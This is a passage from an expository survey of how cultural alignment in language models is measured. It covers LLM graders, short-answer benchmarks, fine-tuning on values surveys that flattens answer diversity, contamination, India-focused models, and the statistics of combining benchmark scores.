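Every grader did worse on the cultural questions. Abdoli and colleagues suggest that a grader can often check grammar against the wording of the criterion, but has to imagine how a native speaker would react to judge whether a cultural reference seems authentic.

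Gaps of this size matter less when the models being compared differ widely in quality. The experts gave the three models average scores of 62.3%, 38.4% and 6.4%, so any of the graders would probably put them in the right order. A difference of three points between two strong models would be much harder to trust, especially if a grader were more lenient towards one model's style. The graders could also see the name of the model that wrote each answer, which may have influenced them.

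The study probably overstates how well automatic grading would work in ordinary use. Experts wrote a penalty only after finding that mistake in the answer being graded, so the correct verdict on every penalty was "present". A program that always gave this verdict would agree with the experts on every penalty, even if it could not process Arabic. The design also favours leniency, because a wrong verdict on a penalty can only raise the score. GPT-5.4's slight strictness must therefore come from the positive criteria, where it withheld points that the experts had given.

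In ordinary use, nobody has identified the mistakes in a model's writing beforehand. If the criteria are the same for every answer to a question, as in IndQA, the grader may not be told to deduct points for an invented custom that the experts didn't foresee. A grader that has to find mistakes without a list needs the local knowledge that the test is supposed to measure.

The human scores are also uncertain, because only one expert graded each answer. Gemini averaged 66.8% on Egyptian cultural questions and 16.7% on Iraqi ones, but the Egyptian experts were more lenient. The Iraqi experts recorded terms applied to the wrong thing about 117 times as often, but invented facts, which are harder to excuse, only 1.7 times as often. Differences in strictness could therefore explain much of the gap, and Abdoli and colleagues decline to attribute it to the models' knowledge. Without a second expert,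 it's also impossible to tell whether a ten-point gap between a model and an expert is larger than the usual gap between two Iraqi experts.

### Practical tasks with short answers

A benchmark can avoid some of these grading problems by setting practical tasks with short, checkable answers. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,610 such items in 14 languages, covering 51 countries and regions. In one example, a user asks in Chinese about flowers for an occasion in late August. The model has to understand the request, work out which festival falls at that time, and recall its customs and what different flowers symbolise. Even if it knew all these facts, it could still fail to combine them into a suitable recommendation.

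Annotators and GPT-4o drafted the items from personal experience, existing benchmarks and social media posts. The researchers tried each item on three models. If two or more answered correctly, annotators tried to make the item harder. For example, they replaced Hong Kong with the MacLehose Trail, a hiking route there, or combined the entry rules of two places in one question. GPT-4o graded the final answers against a reference answer.

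Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 44.5% with web search and 37.9% without. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 scored about 37% without search. All these models date from 2025 and have since been replaced. The scores are low partly because the items were filtered to be hard, so they don't mean that the models would fail more than half of users' everyday requests. Translating the items into English lowered Gemini's score by eight points. Lin and colleagues suggest that translation removes cultural cues, which matter because the items don't state the culture directly.

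The collection has a Chinese slant that isn't apparent from its list of languages. Chinese annotators were responsible for the Japanese, Korean, Spanish and English items, and the researchers searched in Chinese on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, for material about other countries. An item about Spain may therefore reflect what Chinese visitors and residents notice there. That perspective could be useful for a travel assistant, but it's a weak basis for judging how well a model serves people in Spain.

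Lin and colleagues acknowledge that questions with short, objective answers do not test free writing. In the flower example, a model can recommend the right bouquet but then write a card that embarrasses the recipient.

The right behaviour also depends on the application. Zhou and colleagues point out that a recipe app might improve by suggesting local substitutes for ingredients, whereas a health chatbot that adapts its advice to a patient's presumed culture could stereotype the patient. They suggest testing a system in the setting where people will use it. For a health chatbot, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality. However, a score for one application is weak evidence of how well a system would perform in another.

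### Tone, humour and readers who disagree

Some aspects of tone are easy to turn into criteria. A Korean expert can specify which level of politeness an email to a director requires, and a grader can check the verb endings. Other preferences are harder to state. For example, Oh and colleagues cite research suggesting that Western readers tend to prefer concise, linear writing, while some East Asian readers favour a style that moves between opposing points. A grader that rewards concise writing everywhere could mark down a text that its intended readers would like.

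Humour is even harder to test, because the same words can have different effects depending on who says them. Zhou and colleagues describe Asian American high-school students who sometimes imitate a foreign speaker's English. A student may do this to help her immigrant parents understand her, or to mock someone at school. Criteria that cover only the words can't distinguish the two. Whether the writer is human also matters. In one AI-generated podcast, a host mentions old films "your grandma might watch". A human presenter might say this from personal experience and build rapport with the listener, but an AI host has no such experience.

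Entity counts and short-answer tasks miss nearly all of this. Expert criteria can include it, but they usually reflect one person's judgement, and people in the same country disagree. Oh and colleagues give the example of gun control in the United States, where some people put individual liberty first and others public safety. A grader that expected either view would mark down an answer that many Americans would find reasonable.

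Asking more people for ratings helps only if the researchers report how much the ratings differ. If half the readers give a speech five out of five and the other half give it one, its average is three, the same as a speech everyone finds passable. Ratings are also hard to compare between countries. Oh and colleagues cite a study in which Chinese and Japanese respondents preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. A model could seem to write better for Americans simply because they tend to give higher scores.

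A benchmark could avoid much of that problem by having each reader choose between two versions of the same text. It could then report how many readers preferred each version. If six out of ten Korean office workers preferred the email with the remark about the weather and four found it old-fashioned, that split would be more useful to a developer than one expert's pass or fail.

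## What does a higher score after fine-tuning show?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on Korean material and its score on a Korean benchmark rises from 60% to 68%. The model may have learned something about Korea, or it may have learned the format of the test, such as replying with one number instead of a paragraph. It may have seen the test questions during training or, if the test is a survey, people's answers to it. On a test of values, it may have stopped varying its answers and started giving the majority's answer. It may also have started answering questions that it used to refuse. A model that refuses 20% of four-option questions would gain about five points by guessing on those questions instead.

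Some of these changes help users, because a model is more useful when it answers in the requested form. But none of them would improve the model's advice to someone in Seoul, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell them apart from better cultural knowledge or closer alignment.

### Closer alignment with less variety

In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small open models (4 to 9 billion parameters) on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. The training data contained answers from 20 people per country to 31 questions, with each question worded three ways. They tested each model by having it answer as other individual respondents, using the same kind of personal descriptions as AlKhamissi and colleagues.

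They calculated two scores from one measure of similarity, $S$, which is the soft score with partial credit for near misses. Let $m_p$ be the model's answer for person $p$ and $h_p$ that person's real answer. Then

$$\text{alignment} = \text{average of } S(m_p, h_p)$$

$$\text{diversity} = \text{average of } 1 - S(m_i, m_j)$$

where $i$ and $j$ are people from different countries. Both scores are multiplied by 100. Alignment is high when the model's answers match those of the people it imitates. Diversity is high when it gives different answers for people from different countries.

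Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but diversity fell sharply. The last column gives results for models trained without the American and Australian data.

| Model | Diversity before | After, all 14 countries | After, 12 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
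| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Real respondents | 37.9 | | |

This is cultural flattening. A developer who saw only the alignment score would have missed it and called all 12 training runs a success.

The alignment gains were also measured on the same 31 questions and 14 countries used in fine-tuning, though with different people. They therefore show that a model can learn how people in those countries answer those questions, but not that it could predict answers to other questions or from other countries.

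The study used only small models and one training method, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce sample answers. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) has a stricter design. It splits 21 survey questions into training and test sets, covers 12 countries, and includes a 70-billion-parameter model and two more training methods. It also concludes that fine-tuning on surveys erases variation between cultures, so the problem is probably not limited to small models or to test questions that also appeared in training.

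### Why the most common answer scores well

Suppose that 50% of a population choose option A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C, and that nothing in a person's description helps to predict their choice. If a model gives option $i$ with probability $q_i$ and a share $p_i$ of people choose it, the chance of matching a randomly chosen person is

$$\sum_i q_i\,p_i$$

A model that always answers A gets

$$1 \times 0.5 = 50\%$$

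while a model that answers in the true proportions gets

$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 38\%$$

No strategy can beat the first one, because the sum is a weighted average of the three shares and can't exceed the largest of them. Two real people from this population would disagree 62% of the time, as would two people simulated by the second model, but two people simulated by the first model would never disagree. A model could therefore gain 12 points of alignment by switching from the second strategy to the first, even though it would no longer represent the population accurately.

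Some studies use a score that favours the majority even more. In *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025) treat each country's most common answer as the correct one. On the same question, a model that always answered A would be right every time, and one that answered in the true proportions would be right half the time. They had models write summaries of a country's norms from survey results and use them when answering new questions. With the largest model, summaries based on the most common answers raised the alignment score by 2.69 points, compared with 0.39 for summaries based on the full ranking of answers. They suggest that the extra information acted as noise. But their score counts only the top answer, so it gives a model no credit for knowing the less common ones.

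The arithmetic doesn't fully explain the flattening, because the models in *Aligned but Flattened* often settled on an answer other than the most common human one. After training on all 14 countries, Qwen2.5 used an average of 1.06 options per question, but its answer matched the most common human one only 56% of the time. On a question about trust in people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", yet nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang, Xu and Zhang call this a safe choice because most people picked that option or one next to it, but "trust somewhat" would have scored about five points higher under their scoring rule.

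Their way of collecting answers also matters. They always took the model's most likely answer, so a model that had learned the 50–30–20 split perfectly would still have answered A every time. Sampling many answers, as Libovický recommends for surveys, would show whether the model still gave B and C some probability. But always taking the most likely answer can't be the whole explanation. If most Nigerians choose one answer and most New Zealanders another, a model that had learned this would give different answers for the two countries, even under this method. Gemma's diversity of 0.5 means it gave almost the same answers for every country.

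Zhang, Xu and Zhang also warn that fine-tuning can harm groups whose views are already poorly represented. Qwen2.5's alignment score for one such group of Nigerians fell from 51.5 to 37.6. The other results support the warning less clearly. Training on all 14 countries raised the score for this group in three of the six models and lowered it in the other three. Only training without American and Australian data lowered it in all six.

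### Adding encyclopedia articles and stories

Survey answers contain little information about how a value affects behaviour, so training on richer texts might work better. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Surveys to Narratives* for ten cultures, including Arabic (represented by Iraq and Jordan) and Spanish (Argentina and Mexico). They trained a separate version of each model for each culture, using World Values Survey data, Wikipedia articles, NormAd's etiquette stories or a mixture. The models then classified texts in the culture's language as offensive or not. The score was F1, which combines the share of offensive texts that a model flags with the share of flagged texts that are offensive.

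Training on survey data alone had these effects:

| Model | Unusable answers, before and after | F1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 20.1% → 14.7% | 23.8 → 27.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 21.2% → 10.8% | 30.0 → 28.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.2% → 0% | 40.4 → 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4% → 0% | 49.1 → 48.5 |

After fine-tuning on survey data, all four models gave usable answers more often, but only the base version of Llama, which had not previously been trained to follow instructions, scored higher. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that the data taught models to follow instructions but did not necessarily improve their understanding of cultural values.

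Format had an even larger effect on MMLU, which was used here to check whether models had kept their factual knowledge. The instruction-trained Llama scored 45.4 before any cultural training and 19.6 after training on NormAd alone, when 72% of its answers were unusable. After training on both NormAd and survey data, it gave no unusable answers and scored 50.4. The low score is unlikely to reflect lost factual knowledge, since adding an opinion survey to training on etiquette would probably not prevent such a loss. The survey data consists of questions with numbered options, so it probably preserved the model's ability to answer in the required form.

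To find out whether the ten versions differed in the right way, the researchers compared their scores on every culture's test. Let $M_{ji}$ be the F1 score of the version trained on culture $j$ when it takes the test for culture $i$. Their distinctiveness score for $n$ cultures is

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{ii}}{\max_j M_{ji}}$$

$C$ is 1 if each version scores highest on its own culture's test. For Llama's survey-trained versions, $C$ was 0.76. The Spanish version scored highest on eight of the ten tests, including those in Arabic, Bengali and Turkish, so what it had learned was hardly specific to Argentina and Mexico.

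Adding NormAd to the survey data raised $C$ in all three instruction-trained models: from 0.76 to 0.89 in Llama, from 0.81 to 0.83 in Gemma and from 0.92 to 0.94 in Qwen. Adilazuarda and colleagues present this as evidence that narratives preserve cultural differences. But adding only Wikipedia lowered $C$ slightly in Gemma and Qwen, and combining all three sources left Llama at 0.76 and reduced Gemma to 0.73 and Qwen to 0.86.

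The formula would also give ten identical versions a perfect distinctiveness score of 1, because they would all tie for first place on every test. A higher $C$ can therefore mean that the versions have become more alike. When Llama was fine-tuned on survey data alone, the matching version scored best on its own test for two cultures. After NormAd was added, this was true for only one culture, even though $C$ had risen to 0.89. The matching versions' average lead over the others still grew from roughly four points to eight, relative to the best score on each test. NormAd may therefore have made the versions somewhat more specific, but by much less than the change in $C$ suggests.

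### What can NormAd test once a model has trained on it?

The training text included NormAd's stories, rules and explanations, so a later test on the same stories would mostly measure memorization. Adilazuarda and colleagues avoided this by testing on other material. A developer who trains on such a mixture and wants to measure a model's knowledge of etiquette needs a test whose material was not in the training text.

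Holding back some stories from each country does not keep their answers out of the training set. Stories in this training set come with background on the country's etiquette, and the Egyptian background includes the rule that a person joining a group should greet everyone present. A model trained on that rule can use it to answer the NormAd item about Sarah, who greets everyone before sitting down, even if it has never seen her story.

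It is better to hold back whole countries from training. If a model trains on 60 countries and improves on the other 15 when the prompt states the rule, it has probably become better at applying rules to stories of this kind. It may also have learned the style of the stories, since GPT-4 wrote them all using the same plan.

A test of whether the model has learned the norms must use a different source from the training data, and preferably a different format. The role-play scenes about taarof would suit a model trained on NormAd's Iranian stories, because the model has to behave politely itself instead of judging someone else's behaviour. The survey of everyday behaviour in 90 societies would also work, since its answers come from respondents rather than the online guide behind NormAd.

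A developer who starts from another company's model also has to consider contamination, which means that the model's training data already included test material. This may have happened with BLEnD's original questions.

### Does training on values help with practical tasks?

Developers often train a model on a values survey, hoping it will also do better on practical tasks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on two tasks for each of five cultures. Most of the tasks involved detecting offensive, biased or unwanted messages. They compared plain survey training with CultureLLM, a 2024 method that adds automatically reworded versions of the survey questions. They also tried a prompt based on anthropological methods, without any training. Their system, CultureManager, uses GPT-4o to search the web for cultural material and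 turn it into training examples in the format of the task.

The table shows average F1 scores.

| Culture | Original model | Prompt only | Survey training | CultureLLM | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 56.3 | 43.0 | 49.7 | 57.2 |
| Bengali | 48.2 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 51.5 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 27.6 | 23.0 | 31.8 | 49.6 |
| Spanish | 48.4 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 53.4 | 54.7 |
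| Turkish | 44.1 | 57.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 61.7 |

Survey training helped in Arabic and Turkish, made little difference in Bengali and Spanish, and lowered the Chinese score. The prompt did better than survey training for all five cultures, though only by a fraction of a point in Bengali. This weakens the case that survey training supplied missing knowledge. If a prompt can raise the Arabic score by 25 points, the original model must already have had much of the necessary ability.

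CultureManager's advantage comes partly from training on examples in the same format as the test. The averages also include spam detection in Chinese and Turkish, which has less to do with culture than detecting insults does.

Results with a larger model were no more consistent. Survey training lowered Llama 3.3 70B's Arabic average from 65.1 to 63.3 and raised its Bengali average from 33.0 to 37.2. Even without this training, the larger model did better in Arabic than any version of the smaller one.

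CultureLLM and a related method, CulturePark, which trains on synthetic text based on surveys, did better on a test that neither was built for. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *AlignCultura*, collected 1,500 English prompts on subjects such as festivals, crafts and food. Automatic judges scored the replies for helpfulness, honesty and safety. The researchers' published results correspond to this formula:

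$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{helpful} + \text{honest} - \text{unsafe}}{3}$$

where each term is a percentage, so the highest possible score is 66.7. CulturePark scored 49.1 and CultureLLM 48.1, while five models without cultural training scored 42.8 to 46.2. At least one cultural error, such as a stereotype or a norm applied in the wrong place, appeared in 36% of CulturePark's replies and 55% of those from Qwen3-8B.

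These results are encouraging, but Kashyap and colleagues did not test the models that CultureLLM and CulturePark started from. A better starting model or more training in following instructions could have produced the same lead. The judges also gave CulturePark a high score, level with Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and close to Claude 3 Opus (50.3). That may reflect real strength on cultural questions or a style of answer that the judges liked. Human readers from the cultures concerned could better judge which it was.

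### Models built for India

Companies and researchers in several countries have trained regional models on local-language text. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) compared six such models for India with six global ones. For four of the Indian models, they could also use CulturalBench questions to test a version of the global model each was built on.

| Global model → Indian model | Questions about India | Questions about the US |
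|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra 7B | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata 7B | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta 8B | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M 24B | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only Aryabhatta improved on the questions about India. There were 46 of these, so a change of two or three points equals about one question. Such a change counts as statistically significant only because the researchers asked every question 120 times, with the options in different orders. This repetition makes the score on those 46 questions more precise, but it doesn't show how the models would do on other questions about India.

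The largest drop was on NormAd. When the prompt named only the country, Sarvam-M got 35% of the Indian stories right and Mistral got 61%. The gap is seven or eight of the 29 stories. In one story, Emily passes the salt with her left hand at a friend's house in India. Mistral correctly said this was unacceptable, but Sarvam-M said it was acceptable.

On the map of values, every Indian model was further from India than the United States was when the researchers used ordinary English prompts. Mistral was closer to India than Sarvam-M, the Indian model derived from it, was. Survey answers are unstable, so the exact positions are doubtful, but the researchers averaged 100 replies to each question, and no model clearly leaned towards Indian views in a separate comparison with opinion polls either.

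Agarwal and colleagues also went beyond fixed questions by asking 115 Indian participants to write four short texts, either alone or with suggestions from a model. Essays written with Sarvam-M were only slightly closer to unaided Indian writing than those written with GPT-4o, with average similarities of 0.575 and 0.559. Sarvam-M's first suggestions for a favourite food or public figure were non-Indian 92% of the time. When the researchers told it that the user was Indian, its first suggestion was always Indian, but it still produced tourist-brochure phrases such as "spices that tell a story", a problem that counting Indian references would miss.

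The study shows that training models in Indian languages did not reliably teach them about Indian life. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training on cultural material, because much of their training data was translated from English. The before-and-after comparison is also imperfect. The researchers used the instruction-trained versions of the global models, while developers of Indian models often start from base versions without that training, so the Indian and global models may also differ in how they learned to follow instructions.

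### Controls for a sound study

The Korean developer's experiment would benefit most from a second fine-tune on non-cultural data, with the same number of examples, format and training settings. If the score rises from 60% to 68% after training on Korean customs, and from 60% to 65% after training on arithmetic puzzles with numbered options, only three of the eight points can be credited to the Korean material. The developer should also report how many questions each version of the model refused or answered in an unusable form.

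A developer can also test both versions on countries that were not in the training data. If the Korean fine-tune raises scores on Brazil and Kenya as much as on Korea, the model has probably become better at taking cultural tests in general. Tests of values should also use new questions. Wang and colleagues trained on 65 survey questions per country, tested on the rest, and checked the results on a separate benchmark called CDEval. Changing the format would make the test stronger. A developer who trains on multiple-choice questions about Korean etiquette could ask both versions to write the email to a director and have Korean readers choose between the two emails.

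Checks for overlap between training and test data need to cover meaning as well as wording. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues searched for exact duplicates between their training and test sets and found none. This search is a sensible minimum, but it would miss a translated or reworded question. Fine-tuning can also damage other abilities, so Sahu and colleagues included a mathematics test in their fine-tuning experiment.

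Any study of values should report diversity alongside alignment. The spread of the model's answers should match the spread of people's answers, both within each country and between countries. A higher diversity score is not always better, since a model that picked among three options at random would disagree with itself 67% of the time, more than the 62% for people in the earlier example. To measure the spread within a country, researchers have to sample many answers from the model instead of taking only the most likely one.

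Finally, the developer should repeat the training with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Across five runs, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that survey training gave Qwen2.5 7B an average F1 of 45.5 on CulturalBench's German questions, with a standard deviation of 12.3. The original model scored 30.3. With that much variation between runs, a single run could have shown a gain of anywhere from almost zero to nearly 30 points.

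## Can several benchmarks be combined into one measure of cultural alignment?

A developer who tests a fine-tuned model on five cultural benchmarks may find that some scores rose and others fell. Averaging the changes gives a single number, but whether it is meaningful depends on what the benchmarks have in common. It also depends on how the developer weights and scales the scores, which can change the result as much as the fine-tuning did.

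### The case for combining

No single benchmark covers much of what people mean by culture. BLEnD has no items on etiquette, NormAd has none on school sports, and neither tests for stereotypes. Each has flaws, such as BLEnD's exact-match scorer and NormAd's unexplained "neither" answer. An average of several benchmarks covers more topics and depends less on any one flaw.

Suppose that $k$ benchmarks measure the same quality, each with an error of standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$. The error of their average is then

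$$\sigma_{\text{average}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}$$

If three benchmarks each have an error of 3 points, their average has an error of 1.7 points when the errors are uncorrelated and 2.4 points when the correlation between each pair of errors is 0.5. When the errors are identical, averaging doesn't help. Cultural benchmarks share weaknesses, such as treating a country as a culture, so their errors are probably correlated to some extent.

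Dev and colleagues at Google Research propose a scheme for combining tests, starting from what a model should be able to do. It should notice that a question about tipping a driver in Japan depends on culture, while one about the boiling point of water does not. It should also work out whose culture is relevant, since "Are chips usually served hot or cold?" has different answers in Britain and the United States. Its reply should be accurate, reflect variety within the culture and have a suitable tone. Researchers would measure each ability with several indicators, and developers would weight these according to the product. For a model meant for one country, they might give little weight to whether its examples come from all over the world.

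To combine unlike results, Dev and colleagues suggest converting them to a common unit, such as the expected number of errors per thousand requests. This can give a very different picture from averaging percentages. Imagine a model that notices cultural requests 95% of the time, identifies the right culture 95% of the time and then replies suitably 50% of the time. The average is 80%. But a good reply requires all three steps, and if they succeed independently, the model gets only

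$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.5 \approx 45\%$$

of cultural requests right. An average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, which may not be how a user experiences the model.

Dev and colleagues argue that a single number often fails to capture cultural intelligence, and that any combination should serve a stated goal. Their paper is a plan and contains no model scores, so it can't show whether indicators of the same ability give consistent results.

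### Do cultural benchmarks draw on the same parts of a model?

Combining benchmarks would make more sense if models used some of the same internal machinery to answer them. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for such overlap in six open models. A neuron here is one of the millions of small numerical units inside a model. For each neuron, with value $n$, they estimated its contribution to a correct answer as

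$$s = n\,\frac{\partial P(\text{correct})}{\partial n}$$

which approximates how far the probability of the correct answer would fall if the neuron were set to zero.

They calculated these scores on BLEnD's multiple-choice questions about food, work and sport. To exclude neurons that merely help with the format, they subtracted the scores for the same items with the question removed. They also excluded neurons that responded mainly to country names. This left less than 1% of all neurons, which they switched off before testing the models again.

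The table shows the results for Google's Gemma 3 12B. WorldValuesBench measures how well a model predicts a country's survey answers, and CommonsenseQA is a general test included for comparison. The last column shows how much of its lead over guessing the model lost.

| Benchmark | Before | After | After switching off random neurons | Lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD, other topics | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 | 67% |
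| WorldValuesBench | 64.1 | 58.5 | 64.0 | 39% |
| CulturalBench | 78.1 | 62.0 | 77.3 | 30% |
| NormAd | 58.5 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 26% |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 | 8% |

Neurons that help a model answer questions about food and sport also help it judge etiquette, so the benchmarks overlap. The overlap is less consistent for values. In two of the six models, the WorldValuesBench score rose slightly when these neurons were switched off. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching them off lowered the CommonsenseQA score by 25 points, so the neurons in that model were not specific to culture.

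Yamamoto and colleagues also looked for neurons tied to single countries. Switching off the neurons tied to Mexico lowered BLEnD scores most for Mexico and second most for Spain, but NormAd scores showed no such clear pattern.

Shared neurons are still a weak reason to combine the benchmarks into one score, because different abilities can depend on the same neurons. Taking away a student's glasses would lower their marks in both history and chemistry, but a school would still have good reason to mark the subjects separately. It would be more useful to know whether models that improve on one benchmark also improve on the others.

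### An average gain of 4.3 points

Sahu and colleagues found much less cultural content in fine-tuning data than in web text. They tested two remedies on Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model from Cohere. They started with 3.1 million training examples, mostly translations of English prompts into 66 other languages.

For the first remedy, they trained the finished model further on only the 474,800 examples that their tagger had identified as cultural. For the second, they trained the base model on all the examples, with and without markers, which are short labels such as "Korea" for the place a prompt concerns. They added markers to the end of each prompt and the start of each reply, then removed them from half of the prompts so that the model would learn to supply them itself.

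| Model | NormAd | BLEnD | BBQ | Mathematics | Global-MMLU-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | 70.8 | 32.8 | 67.0 | 60.1 | 53.5 |
| Change after training on cultural data only | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −5.0 | −1.6 |
| Base model trained without markers | 65.4 | 30.0 | 41.3 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| Change with markers | +8.0 | −1.0 | +6.0 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

Averaged over the three cultural benchmarks, the markers raised the score by

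$$\frac{8.0 - 1.0 + 6.0}{3} \approx 4.3 \text{ points}$$

while training on cultural data alone lowered it by 0.2 and also cost the model five points in mathematics. On these figures, markers look like the better remedy.

The average gain depends on which benchmarks are included. It is 2.5 points without NormAd, 3.5 without BBQ and 7.0 without BLEnD. With all three included and NormAd and BBQ weighted equally, the average would be negative only if BLEnD had more than 87.5% of the total weight.

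The choice of prompt matters more. The 8.0 gain on NormAd comes from one of four set-ups, the one where the model answered in several languages without reasoning first.

| NormAd prompt | Change with markers | Change after training on cultural data only |
|---|---|---|
| Several languages, no reasoning | +8.0 | +0.2 |
| Several languages, with reasoning | −3.9 | +0.4 |
| English, no reasoning | +2.8 | +3.4 |
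| English, with reasoning | −3.7 | +1.2 |
| Average | +0.8 | +1.3 |

Averaged over the four prompts, training on cultural data did slightly better on NormAd than the markers. Switching from the multilingual prompt without reasoning to the one with reasoning reduces the markers' average gain across the three benchmarks from 4.3 points to 0.4. If BBQ is also left out, the markers show an average loss of about 2.5 points.

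Reasoning probably matters because writing a few labels before answering already gives the model a little preparation, which could help most when it has no other chance to reason. Sahu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their markers also included the subject and the type of task, and they did not train a version with only the subject and task labels, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the cultural ones. Each result comes from a single run.

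### Correcting for guessing

NormAd, BLEnD and BBQ scores are all percentages, but a point does not mean the same thing on each. A model can guess on NormAd and BBQ, whereas the low BLEnD scores here are for short answers, which are almost impossible to guess. The correction used earlier for multiple-choice tests divides each gain by the share of the scale above chance. With three possible answers, that share is two-thirds:

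$$\frac{8.0}{2/3} = 12.0 \qquad\qquad \frac{6.0}{2/3} = 9.0$$

The BLEnD loss stays at 1.0, so the average gain rises from 4.3 points to 6.7.

Even this simple correction requires a judgement about how many possible answers NormAd had in this experiment. The original version has three, but the scores look more like those of a version with only "yes" and "no". Without markers or reasoning, a model that Sahu and colleagues trained only on English data scored 48.2% in English, close to the 48.1% that a model would score on NormAd's acceptable and unacceptable stories by calling them all unacceptable. If there were two answers, the corrected NormAd gain would be 16.0 points and the average 8.0.

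The same experiment can therefore yield an average gain of 4.3, 6.7 or 8.0 points without any change in the model's answers. The correction is reasonable for measuring how much a model knows, but it gives more influence to tests that are easy to guess on. A developer should choose the scale before seeing the results.

### Sampling error when questions repeat

A full run of BLEnD has 8,000 questions, but they are not independent, because the same 500 are repeated for each of 16 places. If training makes a model answer the question about preschool snacks with a long explanation instead of a food, the score for that question may fall in all 16 places.

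The formula for averaging benchmarks also applies here, with the 16 versions of a question in place of the $k$ benchmarks. Let $d$ be the share of questions that only one of the two models gets right, and let $r$ now be the correlation between the changes on two versions of the same question. For a small difference between the models, the standard error is about

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{8{,}000}\,(1 + 15r)}$$

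If $d$ is 20% and the versions are independent, the standard error is 0.5 points, and a loss of 1.0 point is borderline statistically significant. With even a small correlation, $r = 0.1$, the standard error rises to 0.8 points, and the loss could easily be due to chance. These values of $d$ and $r$ are illustrative. A researcher with the individual answers could avoid assuming them by repeatedly resampling whole questions, keeping the answers for all 16 places together, and measuring how much the result varies.

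More questions wouldn't remove the uncertainty about which benchmarks to include. If NormAd, BLEnD and BBQ were a random sample of possible cultural benchmarks, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain would run from about −7 to +16 points. They are not a random sample, but the width of the interval shows that three results this different are a poor guide to the result on a fourth benchmark.

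### Separating a quality from the way it is tested

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether tests measure the traits they are supposed to. Researchers measure several traits with each of several methods, then put all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod table.

A small cultural version might test 40 models on knowledge of customs and judgement of etiquette, using multiple-choice questions and written answers that another model grades. The correlations below are invented, and the figures in brackets are each test's reliability.

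| | Customs, multiple choice | Etiquette, multiple choice | Customs, written | Etiquette, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Etiquette, multiple choice | 0.70 | (0.88) | | |
| Customs, written | 0.45 | 0.25 | (0.85) | |
| Etiquette, written | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.75 | (0.82) |

The two customs tests have a correlation of 0.45, and the two etiquette tests have a correlation of 0.40. Both correlations are higher than those between tests that differ in both subject and format (0.25 and 0.20), so there is some convergent validity. But tests in the same format correlate much more strongly (0.70 and 0.75), even when their subjects differ. Averaging the two multiple-choice tests would therefore give a stable score that mostly reflected skill at multiple-choice questions.

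If the two customs tests instead correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with the etiquette tests, separate scores for customs and etiquette would be well justified. If all the correlations were around 0.9, a single score would lose little information, but it might mainly measure general ability rather than culture.

The Tiny Aya experiment doesn't provide enough data to fill in such a table, because it tests each quality in only one format. Its results suggest that format could matter. With markers, the multilingual model improved on NormAd, BBQ and Global-MMLU-Lite, where it picks an answer from a list, but not on BLEnD or the mathematics test, where it produces one. The model trained only on English data fits this pattern less well, since the markers raised its mathematics score by 3.4 points and lowered its Global-MMLU-Lite score by 0.7.

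### What 56 other benchmarks showed

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the same reasoning on a large scale. They tested 53 models on 17 benchmarks of capabilities (such as reasoning) and 39 of safety (such as bias and refusal of harmful requests). They grouped the benchmarks by what each claims to measure, then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or whose scores depended too much on output format, which left 48 for the main analysis.

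Tests of the same capability generally agreed, but they agreed about as closely with tests of other capabilities, so knowledge and reasoning, for example, were hard to tell apart. Tests of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of bias tests ranked the models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders.

In a regression, sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks more strongly than sharing a concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. Desai and colleagues also compared tests of racial and gender bias. They found that scores for the two kinds of bias within one benchmark were more alike than scores for the same kind in different benchmarks.

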